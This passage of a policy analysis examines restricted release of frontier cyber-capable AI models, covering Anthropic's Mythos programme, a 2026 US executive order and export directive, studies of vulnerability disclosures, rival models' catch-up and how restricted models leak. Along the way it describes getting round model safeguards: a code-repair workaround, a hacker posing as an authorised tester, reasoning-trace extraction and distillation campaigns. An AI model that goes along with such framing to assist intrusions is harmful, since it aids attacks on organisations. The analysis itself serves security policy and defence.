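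The length of the government's head start was in dispute. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. A long head start gives officials time to test a model and protect federal systems, but it also delays access for the companies that would repair everyone else's software. If rivals are six months behind, 90 days would use up half of the defenders' lead, and 30 days would use up a sixth.

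The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The criteria for covered models are secret, whereas the European Union publishes the criteria for its risk categories, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. Some secrecy is defensible, because a published test would show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA, and a developer could tune a model to score just below the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that officials may also share assessments with developers and researchers where appropriate. None of this explains why the order lacks criteria for partners, and without them a hospital supplier that wants early access cannot tell what it has to prove.

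The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that companies could come to feel they must follow the order's voluntary terms. A&O Shearman expected much the same, because a developer that did not participate might face more scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

Early access also creates another place from which a model could leak. The order requires submitted models to be protected against insiders and covered by confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). After the thefts from the CIA and the NSA, developers have good reason to ask how officials will meet these requirements. A&O Shearman advises developers to check what they will have to share, who will receive it and how the government will protect any model weights.

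Another part of the order comes closer to promoting access. It directs CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also created the vulnerability clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle.

### Eighteen days in June

The government soon used a stronger power than the voluntary framework. On 12 June, it sent Anthropic an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company switched off both models for everyone.

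Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government has not published its technical case, so outsiders must rely mainly on the company's account.

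On 26 June the Commerce Department let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, about half as many as had been in Glasswing. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to take further steps against misuse. Anthropic said a new filter blocked the reported workaround more than 99 per cent of the time, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

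The NSA was using the latest Mythos model, Anthropic's most restricted product, and was among the users affected by the directive. Nextgov also reports that Anthropic had trouble extending Mythos across the government, including to a cybersecurity agency that seemed an obvious user. Meanwhile the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, was trying to keep Anthropic out of government work. It had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. A judge blocked parts of that decision, and the government appealed.

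The directive also affected OpenAI, which, at the administration's request, first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. The company accepted this as a short-term step but said it did not want government reviews of access to become the long-term default. The framework in the 2 June order was still being designed, so officials were approving users without an agreed procedure.

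### The NSA as tester, user and adviser

The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director decides which models are covered. The agency also uses such models, and the government it belongs to helps choose the other users. The law firm Ropes & Gray called putting an intelligence agency in the lead role for evaluating commercial AI a significant choice.

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones. A model that helps a company find flaws in its products may find flaws the agency is keeping secret. The NSA once withheld a flaw in Cisco's security products, for example, and by June 2026 Cisco had access to Mythos through Glasswing. If the NSA were still withholding flaws in a company's products, it would risk losing the use of them each time that company got a better model. It would also have a reason to set the benchmark low,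 so that more models came to the government first.

In the 30 days before other partners get a model, an agency could search widely used software for flaws that nobody else has had the chance to find. The agency would ordinarily submit those flaws to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), but the submission deadline is loose enough that it could study them for a few weeks first. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed anyone's access or used its early access in this way.

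The best argument for giving the NSA this work is its expertise, since people who cannot write exploits will struggle to judge a model that can. Hennessey made a similar argument against moving the VEP's secretariat out of the NSA. That expertise justifies giving the NSA a large part in the testing, but it doesn't mean the agency must also have a say in who else gets the model. Britain has a partial alternative in its AI Security Institute, which tests models but is not a spy agency.

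### Access decisions compared with the VEP

The VEP has many faults, but its rules are more developed than those for choosing who may use a model.

| | VEP | Federal role under the June 2026 order | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board of ten departments and agencies | The NSA's director on models; officials and developers on partners | Anthropic, with the government for the top tier |
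| Criteria | Published, but without weights | Classified for models, none for partners | Published for each tier |
| Time limit or review | Yearly review of each retained flaw | At most 30 days of early government access | Review by Anthropic at any time |
| Appeal | For agencies, through the National Security Council | None in A&O Shearman's summary | A new application after seven days |
| Reporting | Yearly to Congress, with a public appendix | None in A&O Shearman's summary | None in the published terms |

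On the VEP's board, the NSA has to persuade departments that worry about banks and power grids. The NSA's director decides which AI models are covered and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and other defence officials, according to Cooley, but none of them has a vote. The Treasury and Commerce Departments have more influence elsewhere in the order, since the Treasury helps design the framework and officials must consult Commerce about it.

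The VEP also has the opposite default, since an agency must justify keeping a flaw secret, whereas an organisation must justify getting access to a restricted model. Both defaults aim to protect the public, one from unrepaired flaws and the other from misuse of the model. But a refusal of access can easily stay in place after it stops being useful. The VEP board must review each retained flaw every year, while nothing comparable requires a developer or an official to check whether a restriction still keeps anything from attackers. Anthropic can review access at any time, but this mainly helps it remove users.

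Outsiders have little means of appeal in either system. Software makers cannot contest a decision of the VEP board, and a security firm that Anthropic rejects can only apply to Anthropic again, perhaps with better evidence. But the wait is only seven days, and Anthropic's program is more open than the government's in that it publishes a list of requirements, which a rejected firm can use to see what was missing.

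The VEP's yearly public page gives little detail, but nothing similar exists for access to restricted cyber models. The public does not know how many organisations have applied for each tier, how many were refused, or how often the government opposed an applicant for Specialized Access. Companies and officials could publish these numbers without helping an attacker.

### Company control, government control or wider access

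Developers have practical advantages in controlling access. They know what their models can do, they can usually see how customers use those models, and they can answer a routine application within days. They also have less reason than a spy agency to want software flaws left unpatched.

Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial interests in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. Anthropic sells its own code scanner, Claude Security, so some of the firms that ask it for access are potential competitors. A firm that Anthropic turns down can go to OpenAI, which limits the damage from one unfair decision. This would help less if one company's model were well ahead, which is when access matters most.

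Government control has a better claim to legitimacy because voters can remove a government but not a company's access team. Intelligence agencies may also know that an innocent-looking applicant works for a foreign state. Anthropic accepts part of this argument, and while objecting to the June directive, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

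The June directive is also the main evidence against government control. Officials gave no public explanation, cut off American defenders along with everyone else, and reversed themselves within three weeks. Supporters could reply that a government facing a possible emergency should act first and explain later, and that a short interruption did limited harm. A law requiring officials to give reasons by a deadline would answer much of the objection. It would not help foreign users, who run the same software but have no vote in the United States. British hospitals were in that position when WannaCry struck, and the June directive specifically targeted foreign nationals.

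Others think keeping so many defenders out is the larger mistake. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the export controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code." He overstates this, since the controls also kept Mythos 5 from anyone who might have misused a partner's account. Ee and Kraprayoon, who argue more carefully, accept that managed access allows time for repairs. But they object that useful models reach people later, outsiders cannot check a developer's claims, and a gap opens between organisations with access and those without. They also estimate, from past trends, that models with public weights are only about eight months behind the best restricted ones.

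The risk of a leak grows as more partners get access. If each partner has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the invented rate used earlier, then expanding from 50 partners to 200 raises the yearly chance of at least one leak from 39 to about 87 per cent. The calculation treats every partner as equally risky and every leak as equally bad, so it exaggerates the danger from a stolen login that the developer can cancel the same day.

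Wider access to a model like Mythos would also do little for defenders who have nobody to use it, such as a water company without security staff. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose the most exposed organisations, pay for suitable tools, and send engineers to install them. They cite an American health programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals, with simulated hospital networks to test them on. Anthropic (2026) has begun something similar on a smaller scale. In October it announced a programme that sends engineers to organisations protecting infrastructure, and free regular scans for open-source projects.

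Defenders can also get a model's results without using the model directly. Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan code they own (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). They receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot ask Mythos 5 for an exploit. Security companies are building similar products for their own customers. This lets many more organisations benefit while giving fewer people the chance to misuse the model than direct access would. However, a detailed list of flaws is worth stealing. If a flaw is in a shared open-source library, a thief could give the description to a public model and try to attack everyone who uses that library.

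## What restricted release achieved and how long the lead lasted

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview so that defenders could repair software before attackers had an equally strong model. Whether that worked depends on how much the firms with access repaired and how soon other models matched it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence on the repairs, comparing firms that had the model with firms that could not get it.

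### How Mosk measured the effect

A publicly disclosed flaw normally receives an identifier in an international system called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Its record gives the date, the product and often the finder. Mosk collected all 176,384 records published between January 2024 and October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database.

The firms with access were the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, ranging from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic already barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models, so none of these firms could join at any stage. For the six months before the launch and the six months after it, Mosk estimated this equation:

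log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

*N* is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected every firm. *β* measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with access. Mosk's estimate is 0.784, or a rise of about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese firms. Glasswing firms had averaged 29 disclosures a month each, so this is about 36 more per firm.

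The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no significant divergence before March 2026, when the partners already had early access, and no effect when testing a false launch date a year earlier. Adding Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, did not change the estimate, but there were only nine, with ten flaws in total.

A comparison with 26 large firms outside China gives a smaller increase, about 40 per cent, with weaker statistical support. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have gained access in June. The gap with the Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months, so the shorter period probably explains part of the smaller increase. Monthly disclosures by Oracle, one of the 26, rose from 28 before the launch to more than 700 between June and September.

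Some of the 120 per cent increase may be due to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Glasswing firms could use from February and Chinese firms could not. When Mosk allowed for this, the increase associated with Mythos Preview fell to about 63 per cent.

### More flaws disclosed, but no fewer attacks

The extra flaws included serious ones. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled. The firms' own teams found about 32 flaws a month per firm after the launch, up from 4. Mosk also checked whether firms were just publishing a backlog. The median time between reserving an identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which points to new discoveries.

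Mosk found that Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent.

Attackers had been exploiting 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, mostly because fewer of the flaws were already being exploited when they became public. Mosk calls this fall suggestive. It is statistically significant over one month only against the Chinese firms, and over three months only against the 26 other large firms.

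The number of exploited flaws did not change. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 377 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those, or 1.7 per cent, within three months. If disclosures double and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share exploited halves even though no attacks were prevented. A flaw found by scanning code is also less likely to be under attack than one found because someone noticed an intrusion.

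The repairs may still have prevented some attacks. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit would take time to appear. The Glasswing firms disclose only about four zero-days a month that are already under attack, too few for six months of data to reveal a moderate change. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks on these firms and found no sign that attackers exploited the additional flaws.

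Outside researchers, who search companies' code for rewards, did not have the model. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in that code and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They were no less likely to stay active. If they moved because the Glasswing firms' teams were finding the easy flaws first, some of the benefit reached firms without access. But their reports on Glasswing code were already falling gradually in 2025, so the launch may not explain the whole shift.

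### From discovery to installed patch

The partners Anthropic chose are among the world's largest software makers and have large security teams, so a smaller company might gain less from the same model. Chinese firms also disclose flaws under stricter national rules, in force since 2021. If China had tightened those rules after April, the comparison would exaggerate the effect of Mythos Preview. Tighter rules would have reduced the number of flaws Chinese firms published themselves, but Mosk found that it rose from 46 a month to 62 after the launch. Public data cannot show flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

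The study also counts only disclosed flaws, which are a fraction of those the partners found. Anthropic reported that its partners had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month. Mosk measured an increase of about 470 disclosures a month across 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months, though the 10,000 include flaws found by partners outside those 13 firms.

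Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the serious flaws published by 21 large organisations. Their combined monthly total had never exceeded about 490 before Mythos Preview, but it reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The 21 include companies outside the original partnership, such as Oracle, Adobe and SAP, so the rise was not confined to the firms that Mosk studied. But Epoch AI had no comparison group and warns that people may also have been looking harder for flaws.

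Aspen Digital, the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, argues that faster discovery did not bring faster repair. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 of them (14 per cent) had a patch. Several maintainers asked the company to slow down. By early November, on Anthropic's own count, 12 per cent of all the flaws it had reported, serious or not, had a known patch. Many of the later reports were recent, so the figures do not prove that repair got slower, but they show no sign that it was catching up with discovery.

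Mosk and Aspen Digital can both be right. Mosk measured large companies with paid staff, and could time only completed repairs. Anthropic's count covers open-source projects, many of which depend on a few volunteers, and it includes unfixed flaws.

Neither source measures how many users installed the patches. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of exploited flaws rose from 32 to 43 days. Customers also have twice as many patches to install when a company doubles its output.

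### When other models caught up

ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and scores how far it gets towards a working exploit. The Last Ones is a 32-step simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Mythos Preview was the first model to take it over. The table combines figures from Mosk, Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

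| Model | Released in 2026 | ExploitBench score | Average steps on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, to selected partners | 57% | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April, to the public | 41% | – |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 16 June, open weights | 21–24% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | 16 July, open weights planned by 27 July | 32% | 17 |
| Strongest US models, average | By late July | 76% | 28.5 |

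OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and some people concluded that Anthropic had no lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to an early version of Mythos Preview that some testers had used, which was close to GPT-5.5 in capability. Partners received a stronger version. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute found that a newer version still outperformed GPT-5.5 (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026).

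Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, other models would have reached its level around November. The strongest American models passed its ExploitBench score by late July, about three and a half months after the launch. Shen does not name those models, and they may include Anthropic's own successor, so it is less certain when a competitor overtook Mythos Preview. By mid-August, however, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones. The best of them did so in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for the newer Mythos Preview.

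The testers had switched off those models' safeguards, which stay on in the versions sold to the public. Attackers have more freedom with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that such models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. Counting from April, an open model with that lag would reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. But AISI matched recent open models to closed ones released before Mythos Preview, and warned that its estimate did not predict whether later open models would repeat the latest jump.

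Kimi K3 partly closed the gap with the leading US models. It took over The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, so by the end of July someone without access to Glasswing could expect occasional success against a small, badly defended network. But on ExploitBench it never achieved full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the leading US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports no confirmed successes on the company's hardest set of tests.

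These dates imply a lead of three to four months over other American models. They imply a lead of more than four months over open models, or about seven months if the usual lag held. Many launch partners had several more weeks, because they had been using Mythos Preview before 7 April.

### The dispute over small models

The security company Aisle claimed within days of the launch that much of this lead had never existed. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, describes giving small, cheap models the code that contained two of Anthropic's best-known discoveries. All eight models found the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked out the whole attack, another worked out part of it, and one rated the code robust.

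The main objection is that Fort had already done the searching for the models. Mythos Preview received a whole program and a short instruction, while the models Aisle tested received the faulty function with an explanation of its context. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish.

This matters because models raise false alarms. After publication, a reader noticed that one model still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired version. Only one recognised the code as safe every time, and three raised a false alarm every time. To use invented numbers, suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 5 of them faulty, and a model catches all 5 but also flags 30 per cent of the sound ones. Its user would have to find the 5 real flaws among about 3,000 false alarms.

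Fort responds that a well-designed system can narrow the search and filter the results, so the system matters more than the model, and cheap models can scan everything. Aisle sells such a system and so has an interest in the argument, but other tests suggest that the set-up does matter. When another security company, Semgrep, gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files and simply asked for vulnerabilities, none identified either flaw. But Vidoc Security ran the same two models inside an open coding agent, and The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* counts this replication as a second challenge to Anthropic's exclusivity.

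Results on real software also vary. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Aisle says it later found six flaws in curl that Mythos Preview had missed.

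The evidence for a lead in writing exploits is much stronger. The FreeBSD attack needed more than 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw gave an attacker room for only about 304. Mythos Preview solved this by splitting the attack across 15 requests. None of the models Aisle tested proposed this, though some proposed other methods, which Fort did not try.

Similarly, Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a large advance in writing exploits, but thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos Preview's advantage there may be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity. Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million of free use, which would have increased discoveries even with an older model, so Mosk's estimate cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of the free use.

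So the restriction mainly withheld exploit writing, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders outside Glasswing could already do much of the searching for vulnerabilities with public models if they had the money and skill to filter the results.

### A head start compared with a retained flaw

A retained flaw and early access to a model both lose value as others catch up. Afterward, a government still has the intelligence it collected, while a firm keeps every repair it made while it was ahead. A flaw that Cisco fixed in May is still fixed in December for customers who installed the patch, whatever models attackers have by then.

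This benefit depends on finishing repairs before the lead ends. A firm that has found 1,000 flaws and fixed 120 by then still has 880 that attackers may soon find with their own models. Its list resembles an agency's stock of zero-days, except that the firm gains nothing from keeping it. A longer lead helps only if the firm can fix more flaws in the extra months, so funding maintainers may achieve as much as delaying release again.

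The benefit also fades, though slowly. Programmers keep adding code, and some of it will contain new flaws that stronger models can find.

### Whether the restriction was worthwhile

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should focus on improving security. Uren describes an unskilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten requests because the hacker presented the work as an authorised test.

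That case shows that ordinary hacking does not require a model like Mythos Preview, but it is weak evidence on whether attackers would have gained from having one. Uren was also writing in June, a month before Kimi K3 failed to achieve full code execution on any ExploitBench flaw. Uren's argument was premature then, but it has grown stronger with each open release.

Aspen Digital makes the related argument that restrictions lose their effect as open models improve, but continue to hinder defenders. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic help, and it had to use GLM-5.2 instead. The filters on public models caused this problem, and they would remain even if developers stopped limiting access to a few partners.

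AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, which is the case for restriction. Mosk's results suggest that large firms used that time. Over six months, 470 extra disclosures a month make about 2,800 flaws. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 per cent a year, outsiders would have found about 160 of them within a year, and at a rate of 50 per cent, about 1,400. Those outsiders would include friendly researchers as well as attackers, so the number of attacks prevented is smaller and unknown.

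But Mosk measured the effect of having access, not the effect of denying it to others. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Microsoft and Google would still have had it, along with the open-source maintainers and smaller firms that had to wait. Attackers would have had it too, subject to whatever filters Anthropic could build. Nobody can observe that alternative. The nearest case is GPT-5.5, whose public release did not cause a disaster, but that model had safeguards and was much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

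The restriction also excluded some people for reasons unrelated to how they would have used the model. Chinese and Russian firms could not use it to fix flaws in their products. Attackers use such flaws in Chinese routers and cameras to build networks of hijacked devices, which can harm people anywhere.

Withholding Mythos Preview for the first three or four months was probably worthwhile. In that time, attackers had nothing as good at writing exploits, large firms were fixing many more flaws, and other defenders had weaker but usable tools for finding them. The case for continuing to withhold it weakened once public models matched it in the summer. By November, if open models followed with their usual lag, withholding it would have denied attackers little.

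## How a restricted model can leak

A restriction can also end early when someone gets past it. An outsider may use the developer's service without permission, copy the weights, train another model on the outputs (distillation), or steal what the model has found, such as a list of unpatched flaws. News reports tend to call all of these leaks, but they differ in what the outsider gets and what the developer can do afterwards.

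| Loss | What the thief gains | Would the owner notice? | What the owner can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the service | The model's abilities, within any filters, until the developer ends the access | Possibly, since the developer normally has a record of each request | Further use, but not what the thief has already obtained |
| Copied weights | The whole model, with no monitoring and with safeguards the thief can remove | Mainly during the copying | Nothing |
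| Distillation | A weaker imitation, usually without the safeguards | Usually, because it takes so many requests | Further collection, but not the imitation |
| Stolen findings | Flaws, and sometimes working exploits | Often not until an attack | Each flaw, once its maker releases a patch and owners install it |

### Outsiders using Mythos Preview

A handful of people whom Anthropic had not approved started using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced it. They had been using it regularly for two weeks when Bloomberg reported their access in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), citing documents and an anonymous source.

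The unauthorized users of Anthropic's Mythos model belonged to a Discord forum whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model*. They reached the model through a vendor, and The Next Web reports that an employee of a contractor working with Anthropic appears to have helped. They did not use it for cybersecurity purposes, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One of them told Bloomberg that the group was interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them".

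Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's systems and had found no sign that the access went further. The wording suggests that the company learned of the group from journalists rather than its own monitoring, though it may have known more than it said. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group still had access.

Two weeks is short compared with the 30 months Trenchant took to learn of its leak, but the story came out because somebody talked to a reporter. Records of requests are little help if nobody has a reason to read them, and people who ask for harmless things through a vendor's account look much like the vendor. Hackers would have made more suspicious requests, but at launch Anthropic was monitoring its partners without blocking them. Mythos Preview had needed at most a day to write each of its two Linux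 exploits from known flaws, so hackers could have used it to write a dozen or more like them in two weeks, and closing the account would not have recovered any.

Criminals also steal access from paying customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, who took API keys from companies they had hacked. An API key is a code that lets a customer's software use a paid AI service. The thieves used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They used ordinary Claude models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. But thieves could steal a key in the same way from a bank or software maker with access to Mythos, and the developer would at first mistake their requests for the customer's.

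### Imitations trained on a model's answers

Engineers distil a model by sending it a very large number of questions, saving the answers, and training a second model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a leak when a competitor does it without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek, according to Fox News.

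By September Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese developers, and it published totals for five of them. The totals cover periods of different lengths, so the last column gives the daily average for each.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
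| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign grew while the US government was objecting to campaigns like it. On 23 April the White House science office condemned "industrial-scale" campaigns based mainly in China, in a memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026), an American think tank. According to Lawfare, Anthropic later told lawmakers that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 a day, well under half the average for May to July.

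These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people read them. It attributes the campaigns using request records that outsiders cannot check, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on AI chips. The NSA, CISA and FBI reached similar conclusions in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). This makes Anthropic's account somewhat more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on the developers' records.

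Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. However, anyone who distils Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, is copying part of a restricted model. The three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. If so, Moonshot had little time to do it, because Fable 5 came out about five weeks before Kimi K3 and was switched off for 18 of those days. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mostly concerns the older Opus models. Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, so whatever Moonshot copied did not make it as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

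Filters that block hacking questions may not be enough. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous cyber abilities even when the exchanges used for training contain little about hacking, because the student model also learns to reason better in general.

For the same reason, developers try to hide a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on a stronger model's full reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers that customers see. The first copy generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests, so a customer who sees only summaries and final answers can copy less.

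OpenAI has become much better at protecting this reasoning, at least in its own tests. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that simulated attacks extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54 per cent of the time and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2 per cent. Real attackers may try things that OpenAI's testers did not. O'Shei also objects that customers need to see the reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent has stopped following instructions. A security team using a cyber model on its own network has good reason to want that warning.

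The best evidence that safeguards work comes from Zhipu, which tried to copy the hacking ability of leading American models before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on copying Fable because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. One developer's safeguards can lead a copier to use another developer's model, so a restricted ability is only as well protected as the least guarded model that has it.

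Distillation is usually easy to notice because it takes so many requests, but detection does not always stop it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, traces the campaign it describes back to early July. OpenAI now bans thousands of accounts in a typical week and sometimes tens of thousands, 新智元 reports. Bans make copying slower and more expensive, but they do not recover the answers already collected, and nobody can recall a student model once its weights are public.

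According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, how much someone gains by copying a model from its outputs depends partly on how many outputs they can collect and how much computing power they have. Restricting access makes it harder to collect outputs. A million extra requests a day would be hard to hide behind one partner's stolen login, but easier to spread among the customers of a public model.

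### How well developers protect the weights

In 2024, RAND published a five-level scale for the security of model weights. Each level corresponds to attackers of a certain strength, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to the know-how behind the models.

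Levels 1 and 2 for know-how are ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds programmes against disloyal insiders, separate networks and checks on suppliers, which should give meaningful protection against organised criminals. Levels 4 and 5 require isolated facilities, staff vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company may be unable to reach these two levels without government help. Weights are easier to guard than know-how, because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. But whoever steals the weights may also learn some of the methods behind them.

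Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most leading developers may already be taking the measures at the lower levels, but they do not rate any company. No outside rating from 2026 appears to be public either, so a Glasswing partner or a government cannot tell whether a restricted model is safe from a criminal gang, let alone a foreign intelligence service. A useful rating would have to cover daily practice as well as written rules, since staff in the CIA unit that lost the Vault 7 files shared administrator passwords.

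No one has publicly confirmed a theft of a restricted cyber model's weights, but the weights of other models have leaked. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Insiders have also taken other secrets. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

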